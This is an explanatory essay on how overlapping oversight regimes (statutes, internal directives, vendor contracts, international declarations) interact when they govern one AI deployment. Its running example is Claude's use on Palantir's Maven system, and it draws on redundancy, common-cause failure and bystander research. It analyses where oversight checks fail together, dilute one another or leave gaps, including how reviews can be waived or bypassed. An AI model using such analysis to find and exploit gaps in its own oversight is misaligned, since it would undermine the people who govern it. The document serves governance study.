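# How overlapping oversight regimes interact when they govern one AI system

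## The rules that bind one AI deployment

An organisation that uses an AI system usually has to follow several sets of rules at once: statutes, its own internal rules, the vendor's terms of use, and any promises its government has made to other governments. An oversight regime is a set of rules together with whoever can check and enforce them, such as a statute and its regulator or a contract and its parties. A deployment is one AI system used by one organisation for stated purposes. When several regimes bind the same deployment, each is called a layer.

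Extra layers of oversight can catch what the first one misses. They can also make the people responsible for the first layer less careful, or leave a use of the system uncovered because each group of rule-makers assumed another group was responsible for it. Researchers have studied these effects for decades in banking, labour standards, nuclear security and medicine. The record on AI is short, and much of it comes from defence and civil procurement.

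### A language model on a classified network

A commercial language model can reach the military through an integrator, a company that builds another company's AI model into a customer's system. Analysts on a classified network can then use the model to help sift intelligence and propose targets. The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, also called the Department of War since 2025) has run a deployment of this kind.

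In late 2024 the AI company Anthropic made its model Claude available on a platform from the data-analytics firm Palantir, with a cloud security level up to "secret". Scientific American reported that, by public accounts, this made Claude the first large language model to operate inside classified systems. According to Fortune (2026), Palantir and Amazon Web Services ran the secure software and the underlying cloud. Mathews (2026) wrote that the department came to use Claude mainly through Palantir.

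Palantir's military product, the Maven Smart System, gathers battlefield data and identifies targets, according to Semafor's *Pentagon reportedly adopts Palantir as main AI system* (2026). OODA Loop's *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to U.S. campaign in Iran* reports that the data include classified satellite and surveillance material. Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026) reports that officials put Maven's users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, and credited it with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the campaign against Iran. That is about 340 targets a day. Rozouvan's *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, which draws on conversations with company representatives, reports that Palantir can automate parts of the platform up to the point where a human approves a target and the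 software connects the firing circuit from sensor to weapon.

Claude has since left Maven after a dispute over contract terms, which was still in court in November 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A senior official told Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that all the Maven work had moved to other suppliers' models months before September and that its users now had OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. The switch brought in new suppliers with their own contracts, but it did not change the statutes, the department's internal rules or the country's international promises. The Claude period remains the best documented because the lawsuit made its contract terms public.

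### Four kinds of layer

Four kinds of layer bind this deployment, and they differ in who controls them and who would notice a breach.

| Layer | Who writes it | Who can change or waive it | Who can see a breach | What can follow a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress | Congress; an official only where the statute allows a waiver | The department's inspector general, congressional committees with clearance, and a court once somebody sues | Court orders, prosecution, cuts in funding |
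| Internal directive | The department, with the signature of the Secretary or Deputy Secretary | The same officials, or a board to which they give the power | The department's own staff and its inspector general | Correction or discipline inside the department; outsiders can rarely sue |
| Supplier's contract terms | The supplier and its customer, here often the integrator | The parties, by agreement | The department and possibly the integrator; the supplier sees no prompts | A claim for breach of contract, or refusal to supply the next model |
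| International commitment (political declaration) | Governments together | Each government for itself | Other governments, from public evidence | Diplomatic criticism |

Congress can ban a use of AI or require officials to report on it, and it has chosen reporting for autonomous weapons. The statutes described in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, require the Secretary to tell the defence committees each year through 2029 which lethal autonomous weapons the department has approved and deployed. None of these statutes bans such weapons. New statutes take time to pass, and the further rules that a Senate panel approved in mid-2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), are still at an early step towards becoming law. Enforcement in court also depends on somebody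 knowing enough to sue. Anthropic could challenge its exclusion from defence work because the Secretary had announced it on social media, but somebody harmed by a misuse of the model on a classified network would probably never learn that a model was involved.

A directive is a binding internal rule of a government department, which the department can change or waive. The Department of War's *DoW Issuances Program* (2026) describes how directives are made. The responsible office drafts the directive and circulates it for comment, and it must consult the inspector general. If another office objects, the drafters may proceed, provided they present both sides of the disagreement to the official who signs. The department's lawyers then check the text against the law and can send it back. The Secretary can bypass this process by setting policy in a policy memorandum.

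In an AI strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to "waive non-statutory requirements" and ordered officials to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the new strategy (Department of War, 2026). In a speech reported on a website of Air University, an Air Force institution, he counted some of the Department of War's own checks, including test and evaluation, among the barriers. The board can therefore waive an internal safeguard for a given project without anyone redrafting the directive that contains it.

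Directives also have a limited reach, because the same rules of procedure require any policy that affects the public or other agencies to go into federal regulations instead. A directive affects Palantir or an AI company only when a regulation or contract includes its content.

A supplier's usage policy sets out what its AI may be used for, and it binds once it is written into a contract. For Claude, the companies that ran the platforms agreed to a version with fewer restrictions than ordinary customers get. According to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), this version allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, and always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

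Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the policy, which the court called "a purely contractual limit". The company could not read the department's prompts, and could not alter a model or shut it down after delivery. A safeguard in the government version gave each prompt a risk score, but it could not intervene, and Anthropic had no access to the scores. The company would have learned of a breach only if somebody at the department or the integrator had told it.

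The supplier's only practical leverage was that it could withhold the next model. A deployed model stays as it is until a newly trained one replaces it, and a supplier can always decline to send the replacement. Hegseth's memorandum strengthens that leverage because he wants the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release, but the department's move to several suppliers weakens it.

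The fourth layer, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, is the weakest. The State Department issued it in November 2023, and 58 states had endorsed it a year later, according to the Congressional Research Service. The other endorsing states cannot see inside an American classified network, so they can only judge conduct by what becomes public and complain about it afterward.

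### Which rule prevails

Where a directive and a statute conflict, the statute takes precedence. Under the Department of War's procedures, its lawyers review every draft for consistency with applicable law, and the department concedes that the Inspector General Act prevails in any conflict between those procedures and its inspector general. The Barrier Removal Board's mandate likewise covers only requirements that are not statutory. Officials can therefore drop a review that the department imposed on itself, but not a report that Congress required.

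A contract, by contrast, can bind its parties to do less than the law allows without any change in the law. US policy does not prohibit the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service, but Anthropic's terms ruled out using Claude for them. An officer can comply with both by using something other than Claude. However, no contract term can make an unlawful use lawful.

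An "any lawful use" clause is a contract term that lets the government use a system for everything the law permits. A contract with this clause formally remains a layer of oversight, but it adds no limits on use beyond those already in law. Hegseth ordered the Department of War to include the clause in every contract for AI services within 180 days.

A judge cannot order the Pentagon to honour a political declaration, and a later administration can ignore one without repealing anything. A treaty, however, is law once the United States has ratified it, and the rules of war that govern any strike rest largely on treaties.

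### Reinforcement, dilution and gap

Reinforcement means that two regimes together prevent more breaches than the stronger of them would alone. Congress has arguably created an example with a statute that builds on the department's Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons. The directive requires senior officials to review certain weapons but lets the Deputy Secretary waive the review in cases of "urgent military need", and the statute now requires the department to notify Congress of any waiver. Under the directive alone, the department could waive a review without telling Congress, and the statute alone would not require a review. It is not known whether the duty to notify has ever made an official hesitate, so the two rules are designed to reinforce each other, but no effect has been measured yet.

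Dilution occurs when adding a regime reduces the number of breaches prevented. In the running example, it could occur if the department's testers examined a model less closely because the cloud provider tests it too. To use invented figures, suppose the department's testers alone would stop 60 of every 100 attempted breaches, and a second group would stop 30% of those the testers miss. Together they stop 72. If the testers relax and stop only 40, the second group catches 18 of the remaining 60, and the total falls to 58, two fewer than the testers originally stopped alone. Nothing in the court's findings suggests that the department's testers have behaved this way.

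A gap is a use or an actor that no regime covers, though each may seem to leave it to another. Directive 3000.09 applies only to weapon systems, and Anthropic's ban concerned autonomous warfare, so software that proposes a target for a human to approve may fall outside both. The law of war still governs the strike, but there may be no duty to put the software through a senior review before analysts rely on it. The closer Palantir's platform comes to linking a human's approval directly to the firing circuit, the harder it becomes to argue that the software is not part of a weapon system.

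Many cases will fit none of the three definitions, because a new regime can also change nothing. A contract term that nobody can police changes almost nothing, although staff and company lawyers often obey such terms anyway.

### Overlapping rules and overlapping checkers

Counting layers of oversight by counting documents can be misleading. During the Claude period, the directive required review and human judgment over the use of force for lethal autonomy, while the usage policy prohibited it. An officer who used the model to run an autonomous weapon without the required review would have broken both rules. But the prompts were visible only within the department and perhaps to its integrator, not to the supplier or the public, so most of the people able to catch the officer were colleagues in the same organisation.

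By contrast, more than one examiner assessed whether a new Claude model was safe to deploy. Before the model went into use, outside cloud providers and the department both carried out security tests and evaluations, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found, and Anthropic neither performed nor supervised them.

In civilian law, the two kinds of overlap tend to occur together. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) compares more than 40 regulatory documents, including the EU's AI Act and data protection law, American state laws, and rules from China, Japan and South Korea. It concludes that a single AI decision can violate several regulations at once and, because enforcement is fragmented, expose a company to cumulative penalties. The comparison uses the texts rather than enforcement records, so the finding concerns the penalties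 a company could face, not how often regulators impose them. Several outside authorities still have the power to investigate a bank or an online platform in that position. On the classified network, an extra rule doesn't add an investigator unless somebody gives one access.

### Why the effects are hard to measure

To tell whether two regimes reinforce or dilute each other, a researcher needs to know how many breaches each would prevent alone and how many they prevent together. Nobody observes all three numbers for the same deployment. Records rarely include prevented breaches. An analyst who decides against running a query leaves no trace, and a lawyer who talks a commander out of a plan may leave only an email. Counts of detected breaches are also ambiguous, because a rise can mean worse conduct or better checking.

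Secrecy hides much of the remaining information. The figures officials have released on Maven's users and the targets struck measure volume. The Department of War memorandum calls for metrics on speed of deployment, cycle time, usage and effect on missions, but its unclassified text calls for none on rule-breaking. The annual reports on autonomous weapons go to congressional committees. *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in November 2026 experts were urging the Pentagon to share more about its renamed AI office, as the office's predecessor had done.

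The public evidence is also skewed towards contracts that end in disputes. Outsiders know what Anthropic's terms contained, and how little the company could see, because the two sides disagreed and a judge published the facts. Outsiders get no such record when the parties quietly honour or ignore a contract. Researchers have had to turn to fields where inspectors and auditors record what they catch to measure the effect of adding one check to another.

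## Independent checks and shared causes of failure

The case for adding layers rests on arithmetic that engineers use for brakes and aircraft. Suppose several checks miss breaches independently, so that a miss by one makes a miss by another no more likely. The chance that all of them miss the same breach is then the product of their separate miss rates. For n checks that each miss a share q of breaches:

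joint miss rate = qⁿ

Three independent checks that each miss 10% of breaches together miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes the same calculation from Jonathan Bendor's work on redundancy in government, where the checks are three brake circuits in a car. Even five poor checks that each miss half of all breaches would together miss only about 3%.

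Regulators rely on this multiplication because they cannot observe very rare failures directly. According to *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009), a study of redundancy in aviation regulation, the US Federal Aviation Administration requires that a safety-critical part of an airliner fail no more than once in a billion hours of use. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, too long for any laboratory test. A manufacturer can instead show that one part has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing over some period, install two, and multiply to get a 1 in 100 million chance that both fail. Most of the calculated reliability comes from the assumption that the two parts fail independently, which is very hard to test.

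### When checks fail together

Common-cause failure means that several checks fail together because they depend on the same thing. In June 1982 a British Airways 747 lost all four engines because they all flew through the same cloud of volcanic ash. The industry had thought losing all four so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat any sign of it as an instrument fault. In 1996 the guidance computer of the Ariane 5 rocket shut down because its software produced a number too large for it to handle. The backup computer was identical and ran the same software, so both shut down for the same reason within milliseconds of each other.

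Engineers often allow for such cases with the beta-factor model. It splits each check's failures into a share β that has a cause common to all the checks and a remainder that is independent:

joint miss rate ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)ⁿ

The first term covers breaches that every check misses for the shared reason, and the second covers breaches that they all happen to miss for separate reasons. If three checks each miss 10% of breaches and β is 0.2, all three miss about 2% of breaches (0.02 + 0.08³). This is about twenty times the 0.1% expected if the checks failed independently.

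| Number of checks, each missing 10% | Joint miss rate if independent | If 5% of failures are shared | If 20% of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.40% | 2.64% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.59% | 2.05% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 0.51% | 2.00% |

The joint rate cannot fall below βq, however many checks there are. If a fifth of failures are shared, adding a fourth check lowers the joint rate only from 2.05% to 2.00%. Keeping three checks and halving the shared fraction to a tenth lowers it to about 1.07%. An organization with two or three checks will therefore usually gain more by finding out what those checks have in common than by adding another.

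Using different kinds of checks can reduce the risk that they all fail from the same cause. Blanken and Lepore (2012), in *Unpacking the various meanings of redundancy*, distinguish "true redundancy", where identical units do the same job, from "mission overlap", where different units do it. Parallel military communication links are an example of true redundancy. Their example of mission overlap is the American nuclear force of bombers, submarines and land-based missiles. Any one of these could have inflicted massive damage on the Soviet Union, and a fault in submarine design would not have disabled the bombers.

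*Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often nuclear plant equipment fails together, using a database that Idaho National Laboratory keeps for the US nuclear regulator. For one type of failure in motor-driven pumps, about 1.1% of failure events disable two pumps at once. For a pair of pumps, that corresponds to a β of about 2%, because each joint event counts as a failure of both. The share is about 1.5% for design errors, 1.9% for human errors and 3.5% for environmental causes such as heat or debris.

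Even this record is gaining fewer new events. Ma and colleagues count about 33 common-cause events a year in American plants in 1997–2001 and about three a year in 2017–2020, and they expect the estimates to become harder to make. The pump figures are also weak evidence about people. Two groups of reviewers can fail together because they read the same memo or report to the same boss. Pumps don't share these causes of failure, so a β measured on pumps is probably too low for reviewers.

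Backups create a further dependency, because something has to decide when to use them. Downer explains that when an airliner's engine fails, an electronic supervisor detects the failure, cuts the fuel and adjusts the rudder. Manufacturers cannot keep adding backups to the supervisor, since each backup would need its own supervisor. In a government department, the official who receives every reviewer's report has a similar role. If the Deputy Secretary waives a weapons review, the number of offices that would have taken part makes no difference.

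### How extra guards could reduce security

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials hurried to post more guards at nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that the extra guards could make the sites less secure. He gave three reasons: common-mode failure (his term for common-cause failure), shirking and overcompensation.

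Sagan explained common-mode failure with jet engines. He assumed that 40% of engine failures destroy the other engines too, for example through fire or explosion. Suppose each engine has a 10% chance of failing on a flight, which is far too high for a real engine but keeps the numbers simple. A plane then crashes on 10% of flights with one engine, 8.2% with two, 11.5% with three, and 15.1% with four. Sagan wrote that Boeing used an analysis of this sort when it decided to give its 777 two engines instead of three or more.

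The beta-factor model cannot produce that rise, because its shared term stays the same size however many checks there are. In the model, an extra check may be useless but never does harm. In Sagan's example, every new engine could start a fire. A new guard could likewise be working with the attackers. In a later joint paper, *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, Bunn and Sagan cite a database in which guards were responsible for 41% of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites.

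Whether an extra overseer of AI could do this kind of damage depends on what it can access. An inspector who can read the prompts on a classified network could leak them, and a tester with a copy of the model could lose it. A regulator who only reads reports poses much less risk, but the inspectors with the most access are also the most likely to catch a breach.

Sagan argued that individuals and whole agencies become less reliable when they expect others to make up for what they leave undone. This kind of shirking has no counterpart in machinery, because a plane's engine does not work less hard when there are other engines.

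Overcompensation means taking greater risks because a new safeguard makes them seem acceptable. Sagan cited research finding that child poisonings rose after laws required child-resistant caps on aspirin bottles, because parents began leaving the bottles outside the medicine cabinet.

His main example was the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in January 1986. A joint in its booster rocket had two rubber seals, called O-rings, so that the second would hold if the first leaked. On the night before the launch, four senior managers at the rocket's maker, Morton Thiokol, at first favoured a delay because of the cold. They changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them of the second ring, but the cold had stiffened both rings.

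Others explain the launch differently. The official inquiry stressed the pressure on NASA to keep to its schedule, and the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that the agency's rules and engineering culture had gradually made the danger acceptable. Sagan replied that these accounts do not explain why the managers did not ask for more time. One accident cannot settle which explanation is right, but the managers' later statements show that they had counted on the second ring.

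Some invented numbers show how large an overcompensation has to be before it does harm. Suppose a department's testers miss 10% of breaches, and an outside body adds a check that misses 30%. If nothing else changes, the two together miss 3%. But if the department relies on the outside check and gives its testers more models and less time for each, they might begin to miss 40%. The two together would then miss 12% (0.4 × 0.3), more than the 10% the testers originally missed alone.

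In this example, the department breaks even when its own check misses a third of breaches, because the outside body misses 30% of those, leaving about 10% undetected (0.33 × 0.3). If the outside body missed 80%, the department would be worse off as soon as its own miss rate went above 12.5%. Adding a second check is therefore most dangerous when it reassures the department but catches few breaches.

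Running more risky projects can cause the same harm even if no one becomes less careful. If the two checks still miss only 3% of attempted breaches but the department runs four times as many risky projects, 400 attempts produce 12 successful breaches, compared with 10 from 100 attempts before. A regulator who looked only at the miss rate would record an improvement, from 10% to 3%, even though the number of successful breaches had risen.

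In *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), the design researcher Don Norman added that the most dedicated workers bypass security measures to get the job done, propping open locked doors and writing down long passwords. People might also bypass an extra review of an AI system if it holds up urgent work. In the Pentagon, the Barrier Removal Board can waive a review that officials find obstructive, so they don't have to evade it quietly.

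### How strong the effects are

Matthew Bunn, a nuclear-security researcher at Harvard, agreed in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004) that guards affect one another's performance. But he objected that no public data showed how strong this effect was, and that Sagan's conclusions changed with the assumed strength.

In Sagan's illustration of shirking, a single guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so six guards provide no protection. Bunn thought it more plausible that each added guard multiplies everyone's effectiveness by some fraction, such as 0.85 or 0.95. The table shows the chance that at least one guard succeeds under each assumption.

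| Guards | Each addition subtracts 15 points | Each addition multiplies by 0.85 | Each addition multiplies by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

A second guard helps in all three columns, but the columns differ on the effect of the third and each later guard. Theory alone is not enough to determine which column describes a real site. Bunn noted that many facilities around the world employ large guard forces, which suggests that the people running them do not see effectiveness collapse after the first handful of guards.

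He also gave reasons why adding guards might make each guard better. Some guards at American nuclear plants had told interviewers that they would probably run from an attack because they were hopelessly outgunned, and a larger force might stay and fight. With more guards, a plant can also require that nobody does a critical task alone. A single traitor could decide a fight if there were five guards, but probably not if there were 20. However, he cited evidence that some plants had met the post-2001 requirements by making guards work longer hours and by hiring in a hurry.

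In AI oversight, a lone reviewer who expects to be overruled may stop objecting. A second body that raises the same concern could make objecting worthwhile. But adding a regulator too quickly could weaken an existing one if the new regulator hires away its experienced testers.

In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) used a computer simulation to test which of Sagan's mechanisms could reduce security. The simulated administrators compare the security they perceive with the security they want, and hire guards to close the gap. The site needs ten guards and starts with eight. With none of Sagan's mechanisms switched on, hiring closes the gap.

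In the simulation, adding guards backfires because of common-mode failure. The managers can supervise only ten guards properly, so infiltrators slip in more easily as the force grows beyond that. Security rises at first, then falls before it reaches the target, and the administrators respond by hiring still more guards.

Shirking alone wasted guards but caused no lasting fall in security, though it made the damage from infiltration worse. Adding a few guards could still reduce security temporarily. In the equations of an earlier conference version, Ghaffarzadegan assumed that ten guards work at full effectiveness, 12 at 70%, 15 at 60% and 20 at 55%. The whole force is therefore worth 10 fully effective guards at first, 8.4 when it has 12 members, 9 when it has 15 and 11 when it has 20. Administrators who can keep hiring make up the loss, but an organisation that can add only one modest extra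 check might remain worse off than before.

Overcompensation alone did not backfire either. It softened the effect of infiltration, because the administrators cut back risky work when security dropped. But over a longer period, they kept expanding risky work whenever security looked good, until the site had little margin left against infiltrators. Ghaffarzadegan concluded that the simulation supported Sagan's hypotheses on common-mode failure and shirking, but not the claim that overcompensation backfires by itself.

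These findings depend on numbers the modeller chose, so they test whether Sagan's reasoning is consistent but cannot show how real guards behave. The remedy that worked in the simulation was to expand the managers' capacity to supervise along with the guard force, after which security reached its target and stayed near it.

Neither side of the argument has ever had much data. Sagan recalled at a Stanford event that his exchange with Bunn had shown them both how little good empirical work there was on insider threats (CISAC, 2017). In their joint paper, Bunn and Sagan still recommend layering several security measures at a site and not relying on any single one. They cite a study in which testers defeated all 120 types of tamper-indicating seal, in about five minutes each on average.

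Bunn proposed collecting the missing numbers from exercises in which mock attackers with laser-tag-style equipment try to break into a site. AI overseers could run a comparable test with little effort by planting known violations in a set of logged prompts and having one team search it. A second team could then search a similar set after being told that others were checking it too. The difference in misses would measure shirking. If both teams also searched the same set, the violations they both missed would give an estimate of β.

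### What the AI regimes have in common

There appears to be no published estimate of β for AI oversight, so the most anyone can do is look for shared dependencies, such as the supplier's own test results. Suppose a buyer, an integrator and a regulator all judge a model by reading those results. If the tests missed a dangerous behaviour, all three will probably miss it too, however carefully they read. For that kind of flaw, β is close to 1, and three reviews catch little more than one would.

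Separate testing reduces the dependency. The cloud providers and the department ran their own tests on Claude, which might catch problems that Anthropic's tests missed. The public record does not show how much the tests differed. Two laboratories that used the same test prompts would both miss any problems those prompts failed to reveal.

Overlapping oversight regimes can also depend on the same testing office. The Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation tests whether military systems work in realistic conditions. The department's 2026 budget request would cut the office's budget by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association, while draft Senate legislation would make it responsible for ensuring that AI and autonomous systems perform as expected against adversaries who adapt. If both took effect, the new legal requirement would rely on an office with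 a third of its former budget.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the office's tests miss 10% of serious flaws today and would miss 30% after the cut. Any increase would cause a senior reviewer, a commander and a congressional committee to miss more flaws at the same time, because all three rely on the office's findings. A new statute that relied on the same findings would not lower their miss rates. Congress has the final say on the budget, so the cut may never happen.

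Regimes can also depend on the same definition, much as two identical pumps can share a design error. Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and the Senate draft uses the same phrase, which the Arms Control Association says has lacked a clear definition. If the department's lawyers decide that a quick glance at a list of targets is appropriate, inspectors who accept that reading could pass the deployment on this requirement under either rule.

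### A study of 480 AI incidents

*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) is the largest attempt to observe several AI regimes failing together. It narrows 1,365 records from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures and harms, to 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026. It then codes each incident against the EU's AI Act, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the voluntary risk-management framework from NIST, the US standards institute.

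Mumtaz and colleagues classed 47 incidents, or 9.8%, as non-compliant under two or more of the three frameworks. For each pair of frameworks, they also divided the number of incidents that failed both by the number that failed at least one. This overlap ranged from 2.2% to 11.3%. They conclude that governance failures are systemic and not specific to any one framework.

The numbers do not support such a strong conclusion. The study classes 77.1% of all incidents, about 370, as failing the AI Act's requirement to monitor a system after its release. When so many incidents fail one test, most failures of any other test will coincide with it by chance. Failures cluster only if they overlap more than chance predicts, and the study does not report that comparison.

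The low end of the range is just as hard to interpret. Only about nine incidents count as GDPR failures. Even if all nine also failed the AI Act test, the overlap for that pair would be nine out of 370, or 2.4%. An overlap of about 2% could therefore mean that nearly every GDPR failure was also an AI Act failure, even though such a low figure seems to suggest that the two laws catch different failures.

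The measured overlap between the two laws also depends heavily on how the coding treated missing records. The coding was automated and relied largely on keywords in incident reports, such as words about recalls, disclosure or investigation. An incident failed the AI Act test if its report contained no evidence of monitoring. Under the GDPR, by contrast, 92.2% of the 219 relevant incidents went into a separate class for insufficient evidence. If those incidents had counted as GDPR failures and had failed the AI Act test at the average rate, the overlap would have been about 39%.

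News stories about faulty systems seldom mention whether the company wrote an impact assessment, so the finding that 99.6% of incidents lacked evidence of one is weak evidence about whether companies wrote them. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge that documentation may be missing because of limits in reporting, and call for experts to check the automated coding.

Timing is a more basic problem. The EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024, so nobody could have broken it during the first four years of the sample, and its duties were to take effect in stages after that. Its monitoring duty also binds only providers of high-risk systems, while the headline figure covers all 480 incidents. NIST published its framework in 2023, and no company has to follow it. For many of these incidents, the study measures how far conduct fell short of rules that did not yet apply. That might still help someone design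 new rules, but it cannot show that existing layers failed together.

Companies' own monitoring detected only 24 of the incidents in the study, and 87.5% of those met the AI Act test at least partly, compared with 5.3% of the incidents that outsiders found. But part of this gap is built into the measure, because the coders treated how an incident was detected as one sign of whether the company had complied with the monitoring duty. The sample also leaves out most of the cases in which internal checks worked best, because faults that a company catches early and fixes quietly rarely appear in a public database.

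## Who acts when several bodies could

The shirking Sagan describes is a case of responsibility diffusion, in which each party does less because others could also act. Checks that share no other cause of failure can still fail this way, since every overseer may see a breach and leave it to somebody else.

### The volunteer's dilemma

The sociologist Andreas Diekmann described the problem as a game in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985). Suppose N overseers all learn of the same breach. Each gains U if anyone acts, and whoever acts loses K, which is smaller than U. If nobody acts, they all get nothing. K might represent the staff time that an investigation takes, or the harm to a reviewer's career from holding up an urgent project.

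A sole overseer always acts, because U − K is better than nothing. With two or more, each would prefer that somebody else pay. In the symmetric equilibrium, every overseer holds back with the same probability q, at which acting and holding back pay equally well. Acting gives U − K for certain. Holding back gives U unless all N − 1 others hold back too:

U − K = U × (1 − q^(N−1)), so q = (K/U)^(1/(N−1))

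All N overseers hold back with probability q^N:

chance that nobody acts = (K/U)^(N/(N−1))

| Overseers | Chance that a given overseer acts, K/U = 0.25 | Chance that nobody acts, K/U = 0.25 | Chance that nobody acts, K/U = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 75% | 6% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 50% | 12.5% | 1.1% |
| 5 | 29% | 18% | 2.4% |
| 10 | 14% | 21% | 3.6% |

The burden of acting matters more than the number of overseers. Five overseers who can act easily ignore fewer breaches than two who cannot. Overseers also don't benefit from the presence of others. Each one's average payoff is U − K, the same as if it always acted, because the breaches that nobody stops offset what it saves by leaving the work to others.

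These results depend on the strong assumptions that all overseers have the same costs and benefits, that a single intervention is enough, and that each overseer decides once without knowing what the others will do. *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma* (Bergstrom, 2012) showed that larger groups still do worse even when only one of several volunteers has to do the work. Communication makes more difference. Diekmann found that the game has a definite rational answer only when the players can talk freely. Two civilian regulators can call each other, but secrecy rules may stop an integrator's engineers from sharing information with the model's supplier.

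The model also assumes that an intervention always works. If one in ten instead fails, independently of the others, and K/U is still 0.25, a sole overseer leaves 10% of breaches uncorrected. The same reasoning gives 7.7% for two overseers and 14.6% for three, so adding a second reduces uncorrected breaches, but adding a third leaves more of them than a sole overseer would.

Besides the symmetric equilibrium, the game has N others in which one overseer always acts and the rest never do. Equal overseers who cannot talk have no way to agree on which one should act. A statute or contract can name one body as responsible, and the chance that nobody acts then equals the chance that this body fails. With K/U at 0.25, naming one overseer reduces the number of ignored breaches if that overseer fails less than 18% of the time when there are five overseers, or less than 6% when there are two. But the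 others then stop acting, so nobody makes up for a named body that is short of money or too close to the people it oversees.

### Groups in the laboratory

Experiments support the prediction that each person does less in a larger group, but not the prediction that the group as a whole does worse. In *Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement* (Przepiorka and Diekmann, 2018), 252 students in Zurich played a game about theft. One player could take 50 units of money from each of two or five others, and any victim could pay 25 to get everybody's money back. The share of victims who paid fell from 47% in groups of two to 24% in groups of five. In theory, the chance of at least one victim paying should also have fallen, from 75% to 58%, but it did not drop significantly. If victims pay independently at the observed rates, somebody pays about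 72% of the time in groups of two and 75% in groups of five.

In *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) tested a range of group sizes. Individuals again volunteered less in larger groups, but it was rarer for nobody to volunteer. Random variation in people's choices can explain this, because a larger group is more likely to include somebody who acts when they should, in theory, wait.

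Responsibility diffusion does not always dilute oversight. Each reviewer may work less hard when there are two, but together they may still catch as many breaches as one did alone, or more. An agency that measured only each reviewer's effort might wrongly conclude that adding the second had made things worse.

Small differences between the players can also settle who acts. In another version of the Zurich game, one victim could act at a cost of 25, while the others had to pay 35. The low-cost victims acted 88% of the time in groups of two and 73% in groups of five, and the others almost never acted. In the last five of the 15 rounds, the low-cost victims' rates were 90% and 84%. Players in the larger groups apparently needed time to see who was expected to act. Przepiorka and Diekmann contrast relying on such differences with appointing a leader, which requires an authority that everyone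 accepts.

Having a slightly lower cost does not always make someone much more likely to act. Diekmann (1993), in *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game*, gave 328 students in Mannheim written versions of the game, in which the benefit was 100 points. When one of two players could act for 10 points and the other for 50, 95% of the low-cost players acted and only 19% of the high-cost ones. But in groups of five, where one player's cost was 40 and everyone else's was 50, only 30% of the low-cost players acted, compared with 28% of players when all five had the same cost.

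On a classified network, acting is in one sense easiest for the department, because it already has the prompts and the staff to read them. An outside overseer might reasonably wait for it to act. But a reviewer inside the department may also face the worst personal consequences for stopping a colleague's project, so it isn't obvious which overseer has the lowest K.

### Bystanders in emergencies

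In 1968 the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané let students overhear what seemed to be another student having an epileptic seizure. About 85% of those who thought they were the only listener helped. Fewer than a third responded when they thought four others were listening, according to Macmillan's *Responses to a simulated physical emergency*.

The experiment measured individual responses, so it does not show that the victim was worse off with more listeners. If each of five listeners independently had a 30% chance of responding, at least one would respond about 83% of the time, close to the 85% for a lone listener.

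*The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined results from more than 7,700 participants. It confirmed that people are less likely to help when others are present, but found a weaker effect in dangerous emergencies. In an earlier experiment by Fischer, described in *The Psychologist*, a man became violent towards a woman. When the man was small and skinny, 50% of participants who were alone went to help, compared with 6% of those who had company. When he was large and brutish, the figures were 44% and 40%.

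*Would I be Helped?*, by Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, found yet another pattern in real conflicts recorded by security cameras in public places. Passers-by offered help in nine out of ten cases, and somebody was more likely to step in when more people were around. The 219 clips came from Lancaster, Amsterdam and Cape Town, according to The Independent.

A breach of an AI usage policy is more like the incident with the skinny man than a street fight. It may be a few lines in a log, and a reviewer may be unsure whether it is a breach at all. The experiments with less dangerous situations are therefore more relevant to oversight, although a reviewer, unlike a passer-by, has a paid duty to act.

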